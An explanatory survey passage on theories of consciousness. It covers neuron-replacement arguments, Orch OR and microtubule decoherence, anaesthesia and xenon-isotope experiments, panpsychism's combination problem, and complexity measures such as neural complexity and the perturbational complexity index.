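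The principle is also conditional: if a system has the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious one, it has the same experiences. The philosopher Rosa Cao suspects that no chip could do everything a neuron does. If she is right, the principle might be true but never apply to a silicon brain.

Actually installing the switch would not help settle whether the principle is true, because you would report a constant red either way. The same problem applies to every test of an isomorph. Chalmers thinks the experience would leave you more convinced of the principle, but it is hard to see why your report should convince anybody else.

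### Is there nothing wrong with Joe?

The fading argument depends on the claim that Joe is rational and healthy. In a 2023 book, Block replied that, in the natural sense of those words, something is badly wrong with Joe, because the processes by which people recognise their own experiences are giving him false results. Chalmers answers that Joe's processes work as well as yours, since he is your isomorph. Block objects that this begs the question, because it assumes that a system's health depends only on its functional organisation. Someone who thinks that experience depends on something else will think that the health of introspection does too.

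The charge seems right, though limited. Chalmers can't use Joe's functional organisation to prove that nothing is wrong with him. Mogensen agrees that the premise needs firmer support, but he expects someone to find it, since Joe's situation is plainly bizarre whether or not one calls it pathology. All the evidence for the premise comes from people with ordinary brains, with no silicon parts, who are usually right about their own vivid experiences.

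### A third way through the series

Mogensen offers biological theorists a way to resist the argument without giving up the premise about introspection. They can hold that an experience is a certain brain-wide pattern of activity in neurons, much as water is liquid H₂O and not just any liquid that looks and tastes like it. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear whether it still counts as *brain* activity, because "brain" has no sharp boundary.

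Suppose a brain is divided into 100 equal parts, and any reasonable cutoff for when it stops being a brain falls between 40 and 60 replacements. The numbers are only illustrative.

1. **No parts replaced.** This is the original person. The pattern is clearly brain activity, and the experience of the game is vivid.
2. **20 replaced.** The pattern is still clearly brain activity, so the person has the same experience, just as bright as before.
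3. **50 replaced.** This is Joe. About half of the reasonable boundaries count his pattern as brain activity and half don't, so there is no fact about whether he has the original experience. He definitely doesn't have a dimmer one, because no other pattern is present.
4. **80 replaced.** The pattern is clearly not brain activity, and there is no experience.
5. **All 100 replaced.** This is Robot, who also has no experience.

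In this series, it becomes gradually less true between 40 and 60 replacements that the person has the vivid experience. The experience itself never fades, because nobody in the series sees pale pink. There is also no particular pair of neighbours of whom it is true that one has the vivid experience and the next does not. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers slowly replace with gold. At some stage there is no fact about whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but there is definitely no bronze of anyone else.

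A critic may object that every one of those boundaries still puts a last conscious case somewhere. Some philosophers also think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On either view, vivid experience stops at some point. Mogensen answers with another analogy. Suppose someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until the sentence is illegible. Experience might likewise keep its full content while the brain activity that carries it degrades, and then stop. The stopping point would be no more mysterious than the point at which faint marks cease to be writing.

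Mogensen's reply requires two assumptions that many philosophers reject. One is that there can be borderline cases of consciousness. Chalmers, among others, finds this hard to accept, because it seems that there either is something it is like to be Joe or there isn't. Mogensen responds that because evolution led from single cells to people by small steps, a sharp first moment of consciousness is hard to believe in. He adds that insisting on a sharp boundary nearly rules out in advance that consciousness is a kind of brain activity.

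The second assumption is holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. Without it, the order in which neurons are replaced causes a problem. Suppose chips replace all the neurons that process vision before any others. If the remaining neurons could support hearing and pain by themselves, Joe would be blind but sincerely deny it, which is the kind of error Mogensen wants to avoid. So he has to say that the brain-wide pattern either counts as brain activity as a whole or doesn't count at all. People blinded by an injury to the visual cortex are not a counterexample, because their brain-wide pattern lacks visual information, while Joe's still contains it.

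Chalmers accepts a form of holism, so he can't easily object to that part of the argument. Philosophers who reject holism often do so because they think activity in a small region, such as the back of the brain, can be conscious on its own. But such activity might be unavailable to introspection. Healthy people could then be wrong about their experiences, which would undermine the case against Joe.

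So a biological theorist who accepts both assumptions can reject the fading argument without believing that anyone is as badly mistaken as Joe was supposed to be. The argument therefore can't rule out that Robot lacks experience, though Robot may still have it.

### Does anaesthesia show that experience can vanish suddenly?

A patient being anaesthetised may be talking one moment and unresponsive the next, and a slightly higher dose can take a group of mice from mostly upright to mostly unresponsive. These cases don't directly refute the premise that vivid experience doesn't vanish suddenly, because an anaesthetic changes the brain's functional organisation. Neurons respond differently to the same inputs, and the patient stops answering. Chalmers has no objection to experience disappearing along with the functions, but in the replacement series every component keeps to the same rules and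 the subject keeps answering.

An abrupt change doesn't require a break in the laws of nature either. A glass that someone tilts slowly will suddenly fall over, although the laws that govern it are smooth. In 2024 the philosophers Sebastián and Martínez used this idea to defend sudden loss in the replacement series itself. As Mogensen explains, they imagine that the vividness of experience, $H$, changes over time according to

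$$\frac{dH}{dt} = LH + H^3 - H^5,$$

where $L$ corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that can go below zero. As $L$ falls slowly, $H$ settles at

$$H = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4L}}{2}},$$

which is still about 0.71 when $L$ reaches $-1/4$. Below that point $H$ can settle only at zero, so the loss of one more neuron would end the experience.

Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that experience obeys such an equation, and that even if it did, $H$ would pass through every intermediate value before reaching zero. During that decline the person would have a faint experience while still praising the bright colours, so the problem of Joe would briefly return.

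An equation of this kind is more plausible as a description of brain activity under a drug. When $L$ is between $-1/4$ and 0, $H$ can settle either at zero or at a high value, depending on where it started, which resembles the gap between the doses at which mice lose consciousness and wake. But a silicon isomorph would reproduce the brain's pattern of activity, including any such collapse. An abrupt collapse of activity under a drug therefore gives no reason to expect experience to vanish while the activity continues unchanged. An anaesthetic would test the premise directly only if it ended experience without changing any neuron's responses, and then nobody could tell from the patient's behaviour that it had worked.

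## 1989 to 2026: Claims that a special kind of matter, or all matter, is conscious

Chalmers's principle concerns systems that copy everything the brain's parts do. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks no ordinary computer could make such a copy, because human understanding involves something that computation can't reproduce. He argued for this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), starting from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

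Let $F$ be a consistent set of rules for proving statements of arithmetic, where a machine could check every step. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence $G$ that amounts to "$F$ does not prove this sentence". If $F$ proved $G$, it would contradict itself. Since $F$ is consistent, it doesn't prove $G$, so $G$ is true. Now suppose that $F$ captures every method by which mathematicians recognise truths. Mathematicians can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that $G$ is true, but $F$ can't prove $G$, so $F$ doesn't capture all their methods after all. Since $F$ could be any such set of rules, Penrose concludes that none captures them all.

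Few logicians accept this argument. Mathematicians can see that $G$ is true only if they know that $F$ is consistent, and rules that described a whole mind might be too complicated for anyone to know that, or might contain errors, as human reasoning often does. Even if the argument worked, it would concern mathematical insight. A dog with a toothache is conscious without understanding any theorems, so Penrose needs a further step from insight to experience.

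### Collapse in microtubules

In quantum theory a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two positions, yet a measurement always finds it in one of them. Physicists disagree about whether the superposition really collapses to one position and, if so, what causes the collapse. Some have suggested that consciousness causes it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that Penrose holds roughly the converse view, that collapse contributes to consciousness.

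He proposes that gravity causes the collapse. A mass in two places would curve space and time in two ways at once, which he thinks is unstable. The superposition lasts for about

$$t \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_G},$$

where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$ and $E_G$ is the gravitational energy of separating the two versions of the mass. More mass means a quicker collapse. Penrose also suggests that no computation could reproduce the outcome. He needs this addition because a conventional computer can in principle calculate everything that an ordinary quantum computer does, though perhaps very slowly.

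The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, which are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide, with walls made of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. Microtubules help cells keep their shape and move materials around inside them. Penrose and Hameroff together developed a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, in which each tubulin molecule can be in a superposition of two shapes. The superposition spreads across many tubulins in many neurons until it reaches Penrose's threshold and collapses. In their theory, each collapse is a moment of experience, and its outcome influences how the neurons fire.

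Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, trace how the numbers have changed. In 1996 Penrose and Hameroff set $t$ at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second. This required a superposition of about $2 \times 10^{10}$ tubulins, the number in a few thousand neurons. In 2014, after reports of much faster oscillations in microtubules, they began to use $10^{-7}$ seconds. The superposition then has to last only 1/250,000 as long, but it has to include 50,000 times as many tubulins, about $10^{15}$, or one in every ten thousand in the brain. The change also made the theory harder to test, since a measured lifetime too short for the first version may be long enough for the second.

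Microtubules alone can't be enough for consciousness. Plants have them, and so does the cerebellum, which people can lose without losing consciousness. Hameroff points to an arrangement of microtubules found only in the cell bodies and input branches of neurons, but cerebellar neurons have those parts too. On this theory, consciousness must therefore require the right "orchestration" as well as the right matter.

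### How long could a superposition last?

When an object in a superposition of positions interacts with its surroundings, the surroundings come to carry information about its position, and the superposition is soon lost for practical purposes. This process, called decoherence, is why quantum computers usually need extreme cold or isolation, whereas the brain is warm, wet and full of moving ions.

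Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly it would happen. For a microtubule disturbed by a nearby ion, his formula is

$$\tau \sim \frac{4\pi\epsilon_0\, a^3 \sqrt{mkT}}{N q_e^2\, s}.$$

Here $a$ is the distance to the ion, $m$ its mass, $T$ the temperature, $N$ the number of unit charges in superposition and $s$ the distance between their two positions. The other symbols are physical constants. With $s$ at least the width of a microtubule, he got about $10^{-13}$ seconds. For a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, which involves about a million ions, he got $10^{-19}$ to $10^{-20}$ seconds. Thought and speech take between a hundredth of a second and a second, so he concluded that the brain is a classical system.

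Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, agreed about neurons but replied that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model of microtubules. He had imagined an electrical disturbance in two places along the tube. In Orch OR, the superposed tubulins differ only by about the width of an atomic nucleus, a few femtometres. Since $s$ is in the denominator, reducing it from 24 nanometres to 1 femtometre multiplies the lifetime by 24 million, giving about

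$$10^{-13}\ \text{s} \times 2.4 \times 10^{7} \approx 2 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{s}.$$

After further corrections for how charge is distributed in tubulin, they arrived at $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds. (Ma and Wang report the result of this reply as $10^{-16}$ seconds, which is a mistake.)

That was still at least 250 times too short for the 25 milliseconds the theory then required. To close the gap, Hagan and colleagues assumed that ordered water and a gel around the microtubules would shield them, which raised the estimate to between 10 and 100 milliseconds. They also objected that under Tegmark's formula, superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, although heat should destroy them sooner. *Quantum Models of Mind* argues that this objection is based on a mistake about which temperature range applies.

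So Tegmark's figure doesn't refute Orch OR as its supporters state it, but their own figure depends on shielding that nobody has demonstrated in a living brain. Tegmark also argues more generally that if different firing patterns go with different experiences, any quantum process behind those experiences must interact with neurons, and the interaction will destroy its coherence. A defender can answer that coherence has to last only from one collapse to the next, so the required lifetime matters again.

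Planning poses another difficulty for Orch OR, because an agent that compares possible actions seems to need copies of its model of the world, and quantum theory forbids copying an unknown quantum state. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) suggests that Orch OR could respond by treating agency as classical and only consciousness as quantum. This would be hard to reconcile with Penrose's starting point, that conscious understanding lets people do something computers can't.

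Experimenters have found quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature, but not the ones Orch OR requires. In one experiment, ultraviolet light excited tryptophan, one of tubulin's amino acids, and the energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres along the microtubule. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced this distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. Even without a drug, the energy travelled less than the length of one tubulin unit, which is about 8 nanometres. Orch OR requires a superposition of the shapes of at least billions of these units, across many cells. Other researchers have found that tryptophans in large networks of microtubules emit light cooperatively. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes testing whether anaesthetics reduce this effect reversibly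 and in proportion to the dose. A positive result would show that the drugs reach microtubules, but not that the light is related to experience.

### The argument from anaesthesia

Hameroff thinks the best way to find out what consciousness consists of is to see what disappears under anaesthesia. In *Quantum collapse holds the key to consciousness*, he points out that surgeons operating on the spine routinely record electrical responses in the brains of unconscious patients. Since neurons' membranes still conduct signals, he looks for something else that has stopped. But the recordings show only that some signals still reach the brain, and its neurons may no longer respond to one another as they did before.

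Supporters also rely on the old correlation between an anaesthetic's potency and its solubility in oil. Computer models of eight anaesthetics in tubulin reproduce it, and *Self-referential processing* claims that no other candidate target can do so. But the firefly enzyme luciferase also reproduces it, so an oily pocket is apparently enough to produce the correlation. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* adds that decades of work on receptors haven't produced a unified explanation of anaesthesia. That is true, but there may not be one, since researchers would also have failed to find one if anaesthetics acted on several targets that all disturb communication between neurons.

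### Rats that took a minute longer

Orch OR predicts that drugs which stabilise microtubules should make animals harder to anaesthetise. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this on eight male rats. They repeatedly put each rat in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose its righting reflex. After three to six sessions they injected epothilone B, a drug that enters the brain and stabilises microtubules, and then ran eight to eleven more. The people doing the timing didn't know which injections contained the drug.

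The rats took an average of 69 seconds longer after the drug than before it (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight were slower.

The drug sessions always came last, however, so the rats might have grown tolerant of isoflurane. Khan and colleagues calculated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds, and some of their estimates suggested no tolerance at all. But four rats that didn't get the drug also slowed down by 69 seconds between their early and late sessions, over about ten weeks. The drug effect also shrinks when the analysis leaves out eight outlying sessions. The interval is then 13 to 43 seconds, and 40 seconds of tolerance could account for nearly all of that. Untreated rats on the same schedule would have made the result much easier to interpret.

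Experiments in mice have since had mixed results. Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, gave several such drugs for at least two weeks and measured the concentration of isoflurane at which half the animals lost the reflex. Epothilone D, a close relative of the drug in the rat experiment, lowered this concentration from 0.97 per cent in 12 controls to 0.75 per cent in 12 treated mice. The drug therefore made mice easier to anaesthetise, the opposite of the prediction. Paclitaxel, another stabiliser, raised the concentration slightly, from 0.98 to 1.05 per cent. Neither drug significantly changed how quickly 1.2 per cent isoflurane anaesthetised the mice.

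Ma and Wang nevertheless write that this work "broadly replicated" the rat result. *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that ran the rat experiment, calls a recent mouse study, apparently this one, a dramatic confirmation. The mouse study does confirm that drugs acting on microtubules can change an animal's sensitivity to isoflurane. But if one stabiliser makes mice more sensitive and another makes them less sensitive, stable microtubules don't always protect against anaesthesia. Differences in species, dose and length of treatment may explain the conflict, but nobody has yet separated their effects.

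The human evidence is just as unclear. Khan and colleagues cite a study of breast cancer surgery in which patients whose chemotherapy had included similar drugs needed more opioid but not more anaesthetic, and their blood pressure rose more when the surgeon cut.

Even if the rat result is real, the drug could have altered anaesthesia by altering how neurons signal, because it stabilises microtubules, which neurons use to carry supplies to their synapses. Khan and colleagues accept that their finding may be compatible with ordinary theories of consciousness, but they think it supports Orch OR more strongly, because Orch OR predicted that microtubules would matter. That's a fair point, but it would be stronger if the mice had shown the same effect.

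### Xenon with and without nuclear spin

Xenon's isotopes have almost the same chemistry, but only some have nuclei with spin, a quantum property that makes a nucleus slightly magnetic. *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018) describes an experiment on 80 male mice in four groups, each given a different isotope. Xenon is a weak anaesthetic, so all the mice also breathed 0.5 per cent isoflurane. The researchers measured how much xenon it took for half the mice in each group to lose their righting reflex, then calculated how much it would take without isoflurane.

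| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Xenon needed with isoflurane, measured (%) | Xenon needed alone, calculated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15 ± 4 | 70 ± 4 |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16 ± 5 | 72 ± 5 |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22 ± 5 | 99 ± 5 |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23 ± 7 | 105 ± 7 |

The isotopes with spin were about 30 per cent less potent. The researchers suggested that these isotopes might take part in conscious processing and so partly counteract their own anaesthetic effect.

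The last column looks more precise than it should. If the effects of the two gases add up, then

$$\frac{C_{\text{Xe}}}{E_{\text{Xe}}} + \frac{C_{\text{iso}}}{E_{\text{iso}}} = 1,$$

where each $C$ is the concentration in the mixture and each $E$ is the concentration that would be enough alone. For xenon-132 the first term is 15/70, or about 0.21, so isoflurane did nearly four fifths of the work. Converting the measured values into values for xenon alone multiplies them by almost five. It should multiply the uncertainties by five too, but they are the same in both columns. The measured gap of 7 percentage points also corresponds to only a tenth of a full anaesthetic dose. If the groups breathing isotopes with spin had received about 13 per cent less isoflurane, the same gap would have appeared. There is no evidence that this happened, and the two isotopes in each pair do agree with each other,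 but a difference this small needs an independent repeat.

The reported difference in anesthetic potency between xenon isotopes apparently hasn't been replicated. *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* treated it as still unconfirmed in 2024. Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, based their explanation on the same single experiment and warned that everything depends on whether it is reproducible.

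Wang and Ozturk propose that the xenon isotopes differ in potency because different amounts reach the target. Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning that they come in left- and right-handed forms and living things use only one of them. Electrons pass through such molecules more easily with one spin than with the other. A xenon nucleus with spin would interact with these electrons, changing how easily the atom enters a membrane or receptor. This explanation doesn't involve quantum consciousness, and it is easy to test without animals by measuring whether the isotopes dissolve equally well in oil and block isolated NMDA receptors equally well.

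*Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* offers another explanation, in which the nucleus affects a chemical reaction between two molecules that each have an unpaired electron. Wang and Ozturk object that light creates such pairs in the best-known examples, and that nobody has found them at the sites where anaesthetics act. If either explanation is right, the xenon result is a discovery about pharmacology, and experience depends on nuclear spin only in the way it depends on the dose of an anaesthetic.

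The same goes for a planned test on brain organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a dish. New Scientist (2024) reported that researchers hoped to compare how xenon suppresses different kinds of electrical activity in them. If the isotopes had different effects, that would show that nuclear spin affects how neurons signal. An organoid can't report whether it feels anything, and most people doubt that it does.

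A related experiment found no effect of nuclear spin. The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed that phosphorus nuclei, protected inside clusters of calcium phosphate, carry quantum information between neurons. If he is right, extra calcium should promote consciousness, and its effect should depend on the isotope. Chen and colleagues (2020) injected calcium-40 or calcium-43 into the fluid-filled spaces of mouse brains. Both isotopes made the mice easier to anaesthetise with sevoflurane, and by the same amount, though only calcium-43 has nuclear spin. A chemical that removes calcium made the mice harder to anaesthetise. These results contradict both of Fisher's predictions, but they don't show that xenon's spin makes no difference.

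The only claim to have detected quantum effects across a whole human brain is based on faint MRI signals that rise and fall with the heartbeat. A critic argued in 2023 that blood flow and brain movement could produce these signals. Ma and Wang knew of no independent replication as of 2026.

### What would count as evidence for special matter?

Even if someone showed that a quantum process in microtubules is present whenever people are conscious and absent whenever they aren't, the process might contribute to experience only by changing how neurons fire. Penrose and Hameroff think it does affect firing. If so, it is part of the brain's functional organisation, and a copy of the brain without it would behave differently. Chalmers's principle could still be true, but ordinary chips would lack the organisation it requires.

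A process that had no effect on firing would be a clearer case of matter making a difference. But stopping it would change nothing the person said or did, so their reports and behaviour would give no sign that anything had changed. Evidence that a special process matters is easier to find if the process does more, but a process that does more also looks more like part of the brain's organisation. McFadden's theory that the brain's electromagnetic field is conscious faces the same dilemma.

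### The inside of matter

Orch OR partly resembles panpsychism. As Ma and Wang describe it, the theory places the ingredients of experience in the geometry of space and time, and collapse gives brains access to them. Panpsychists treat experience as equally basic, but their theories usually do not rely on microtubules.

The main argument that all matter is conscious starts from the claim that physics describes only what matter does. An electron's mass, for example, determines how it resists acceleration and attracts other things, and its charge determines how it pushes and pulls on other charges. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics describes the structure of the world but not its intrinsic nature, meaning what the things in that structure are like in themselves. He thought the exception was events in our own heads, some of which we know directly by having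 them. Russell didn't conclude that electrons have experiences, but later philosophers used his argument to suggest that they might.

Galen Strawson went further in *Realistic Monism* (2006). He argued that experience certainly exists, that it is physical, and that it can't have come from ingredients that wholly lack it, because that would be unlike any emergence we understand. No single water molecule is liquid, but someone who knew how the molecules move and attract one another could see why water flows. Strawson held that nothing comparable explains how matter without experience could produce it. He concluded that at least some basic constituents of matter must already have experience, and he thought it simplest to suppose that they all do.

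In *Galileo's Error* (2019), Philip Goff relies more on simplicity. He argues that the only intrinsic nature we know is that of our own brains, and that it consists of experience, so the simplest guess is that the rest of matter has a similar nature.

This conclusion generalises from brains, the only things we know from the inside, to everything else. Brains are among the most unusual objects we know of, so we shouldn't expect other things to resemble them. Some philosophers of physics also deny that anything lies behind the structure that physics describes. Strawson's argument is harder to answer, because it depends on a gap in explanation that most people recognise. But many physicalists think the gap is in our understanding, not in nature, so they don't accept that emergence is impossible.

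Even if panpsychism is true, it doesn't favour neurons over silicon, because carbon and silicon atoms are both made of protons, neutrons and electrons. At this level, materials differ in how those particles are organised.

### Twelve men and a sentence

The hardest problem for panpsychists is explaining how conscious particles could make up a conscious person. William James described it in 1890, using the example of twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence. However close together they stand, nobody is aware of the whole sentence. William Seager named this the combination problem in 1995.

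The main difficulty is that even if billions of particles each have some tiny experience, it doesn't seem to follow that there is also one larger subject who has your experiences. Another is that physicists recognise only a few kinds of particle, which would seem to provide only a few basic qualities of experience, yet people experience colours, smells, itches and moods. A visual field also looks nothing like a description of the brain's particles.

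Panpsychists have several answers. Goff once suggested that a special relation bonds subjects together, and that we can't observe it because physics reveals only structure. He has also defended the view that the universe as a whole is the basic subject, though he then has to explain how it contains smaller ones like us. Others hold that small subjects fuse, so that the particles' experiences cease to exist separately when yours begins. Panpsychists have not yet explained in any detail how any of these would work. Strawson's complaint about emergence therefore partly applies to panpsychism too, since a new subject appears and nothing about the old ones explains why. A panpsychist can still say that getting experience from simpler experience is less mysterious than getting it from none.

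Physicists describe entangled particles by a single state that isn't just a list of the states of each. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, argues that a collective quantum state of microtubules would solve the problem of how the brain binds its activity into one experience. But entanglement is extremely common, and decoherence happens because a system becomes entangled with its surroundings. If entanglement alone united subjects, your mind would include the air in the room. Orch OR avoids this by counting a state as one experience only if it collapses as one, but this requires superpositions that nobody has observed in a brain.

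### Does anaesthesia refute panpsychism?

A common objection is that if matter were conscious, patients under anaesthesia would be too, since the matter of their brains is all still there.

Panpsychism is compatible with everything observed in patients under anaesthesia. Panpsychists say that the constituents of the brain have experience, not that every collection of them forms a subject. They can say that propofol ends the patient's unified experience while the simple experiences of the particles continue. On this view, the patient remembers nothing because there was no unified experience to remember, and an electron can't form memories or answer the anaesthetist's questions.

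Anaesthesia does limit how panpsychists can explain combination, though. They can't hold that conscious particles are enough for a human mind, even with the right wiring, because an anaesthetised brain has both. Whatever unites the particles must be present in the waking brain, stop within a minute or so of an injection, and return when the drug wears off. It must also exclude the cerebellum, or at least not need it. The natural candidates are ways the brain's activity is coordinated, such as the integrated information defined in Tononi's theory.

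Some panpsychists say instead that every collection of particles is a subject, including an anaesthetised brain, or your left foot and the moon taken together. They don't have to say when particles combine to form a subject, but they still have to explain why a waking brain has rich, orderly experience and an anaesthetised one doesn't. The particles are the same in both, so only their organisation can explain the difference, and these panpsychists need the necessity claim too.

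It is hard to see how anyone could test whether the simple experiences exist. They leave no memories and produce no reports. In the usual version of the view, they also don't change how particles move, because experience is supposed to be the inner nature of the properties physics already describes. Every instrument would give the same readings whether electrons had experiences or some other inner nature.

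Testing a rule for combination is more realistic. If a panpsychist proposes that a certain kind of coordination turns particles into a subject, researchers can check whether people lose and regain consciousness as that coordination stops and resumes. A match would support the rule, but a physicalist could adopt the same rule and say that coordination produces experience where there was none before. The rule might also apply to systems smaller than a whole brain, such as a patch of cortex that stays active while the rest of an anaesthetised brain is quiet. A panpsychist and a physicalist who shared the rule would agree on whether that patch was conscious and disagree only on whether its atoms were.

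## 1994 to 2026: Measuring the organisation that consciousness seems to need

Testing a rule about which kind of coordination goes with consciousness requires a way to measure coordination. Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed one in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). They started from the observation that different brain areas specialise, with some cells responding to colour and others to movement, yet the areas work closely together whenever an animal perceives or does something. Their measure, *neural complexity*, is high only when a system is both specialised and unified. It is low if the areas act independently or if they all do the same thing.

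### Neural complexity in four units

The definition uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable a set of units is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the set's $i$th possible state. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and two separate coins have 2 bits. If you split a system into a subset $S$ and the remainder $R$, the mutual information between them is

$$MI(S;R) = H(S) + H(R) - H(S,R).$$

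This is how much you learn about one side by looking at the other. For a system of $n$ units, neural complexity is

$$C_N = \sum_{k=1}^{n/2} \big\langle MI(S_k;R) \big\rangle,$$

where $S_k$ is a subset of $k$ units and the angle brackets mean the average over all subsets of that size. With four units there are two averages to add, one for single units and one for pairs.

Suppose first that the four units are four separate coins. A single coin has 1 bit of entropy, the other three have 3 bits and all four together have 4, so the mutual information between the one and the three is $1 + 3 - 4 = 0$. Between one pair and the other, it is $2 + 2 - 4 = 0$. The neural complexity is therefore 0 bits, even though the system is as unpredictable as four coins can be.

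Now let all four units be copies of one coin. Every subset has 1 bit and so does the whole, so each split gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. The total is $1 + 1 = 2$ bits.

In the third system, two units are separate coins, $p$ and $q$. Another is "$p$ xor $q$", which is 1 when $p$ and $q$ differ and 0 when they match, and the last is a copy of $p$. The two coins determine the other two units, so the whole system has 2 bits.

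| Split | Entropy of each side | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Any one unit, and the other three | 1 and 2 | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 |
| $p$ and $q$, and the other two | 2 and 2 | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 |
| $p$ and $p$ xor $q$, and the other two | 2 and 2 | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 |
| The two copies of $p$, and the other two | 1 and 2 | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 |

Single units average 1 bit. Pairs average $(2 + 2 + 1)/3 \approx 1.67$, so the total is about 2.67 bits.

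The lead over four identical copies looks small because four units allow little variety. A hundred copies of one coin would score 50 bits, 1 for each subset size from 1 to 50. A subset of $k$ binary units can share at most $k$ bits with the rest, so a hundred units can score at most $1 + 2 + \dots + 50 = 1{,}275$ bits, and a well-mixed system can come close to that.

The formula is difficult to use in practice mainly because it requires every possible split, as *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* (2016) points out. There are about $5 \times 10^{22}$ ways to divide just 80 brain regions into two halves. *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation* used 10,000 random splits instead to estimate the neural complexity of brain scans. *A probabilistic study of neural complexity* (2009) uses a different definition, which averages over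 all subset sizes, including the empty set and the whole system. This turns 2 and 2.67 into 0.6 and 0.73. The three systems keep the same order, but scores from the two definitions aren't comparable.

Neural complexity is calculated from observed activity, so it also can't by itself distinguish interaction between brain areas from common input, even with more computing power. Two areas that receive the same signal from a third will share information even if neither affects the other.

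### A magnetic pulse and its echo

The perturbational complexity index, or PCI, gets around this by disturbing the brain and recording what follows. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, calculated it in these steps:

1. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which makes neurons in a small patch of cortex fire. The researchers repeat this a hundred or more times.
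2. Some 60 electrodes on the scalp record the EEG for the next 300 milliseconds. Averaging the recordings cancels activity that has nothing to do with the pulse.
3. A computer model estimates where in the cortex the averaged signals came from.
4. A statistical test compares each place at each moment with the activity before the pulse. The result is a map of ones and zeros, with a 1 wherever the pulse had a significant effect.
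5. A compression algorithm measures how much pattern the map contains.
6. The researchers divide by the value expected for a random map with the same proportion of ones. Otherwise a nearly empty map would differ from a full one simply because it was nearly empty.

The compression method dates from 1976 and is a relative of the one that makes zip files. Read a string of digits from the left and cut it into pieces. Each piece copies earlier digits for as long as it can, then adds the first digit that breaks the match. Take these two strings, which both have six ones and six zeros:

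- 010101010101 becomes 0 · 1 · 0101010101. From the third digit onwards, every digit repeats the one two places before it, so one piece runs to the end. That makes three pieces.
- 011010010101 becomes 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 10101. The last piece copies the earlier run 1010, which a 0 followed the first time and a 1 follows now. That makes five pieces.

If $c$ is the number of pieces, $L$ the number of entries in the map and $H$ the entropy of a single entry, given the proportion of ones, then

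$$\text{PCI} = \frac{c \log_2 L}{L H}.$$

A long random map scores about 1. Real brains score much less.

PCI can be low because the response to a pulse stays local or because many areas respond in the same way. When one person was awake, a pulse set off a long chain of responses in many areas. During deep sleep, the same pulse produced only a short local response. A stronger pulse reached much of the cortex, but the areas all rose and fell together in one large slow wave, which compresses well. The person's PCI was 0.51 awake and 0.21 and 0.23 in the two sleep sessions, so a bigger response doesn't by itself mean a higher score. The two causes of a low score correspond roughly to the separate coins and the identical copies.

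Casali and colleagues compared 52 people:

| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

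The people who slept or took drugs were also among the 32 measured awake. People under lighter propofol sedation responded only to loud calling or a mild shake, and they scored between 0.34 and 0.42. One person scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking.

Propofol strengthens the effect of GABA, xenon blocks NMDA receptors, and sleep involves no drug, yet the scores fall in the same range. This is good evidence that these conditions share a change in how parts of the cortex interact. A molecular change common to all three is much harder to find.

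### Patients above the line

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, looked for a cutoff on the index using 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could all say afterwards whether they had experienced anything. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions, including dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, from the unconscious ones without error.

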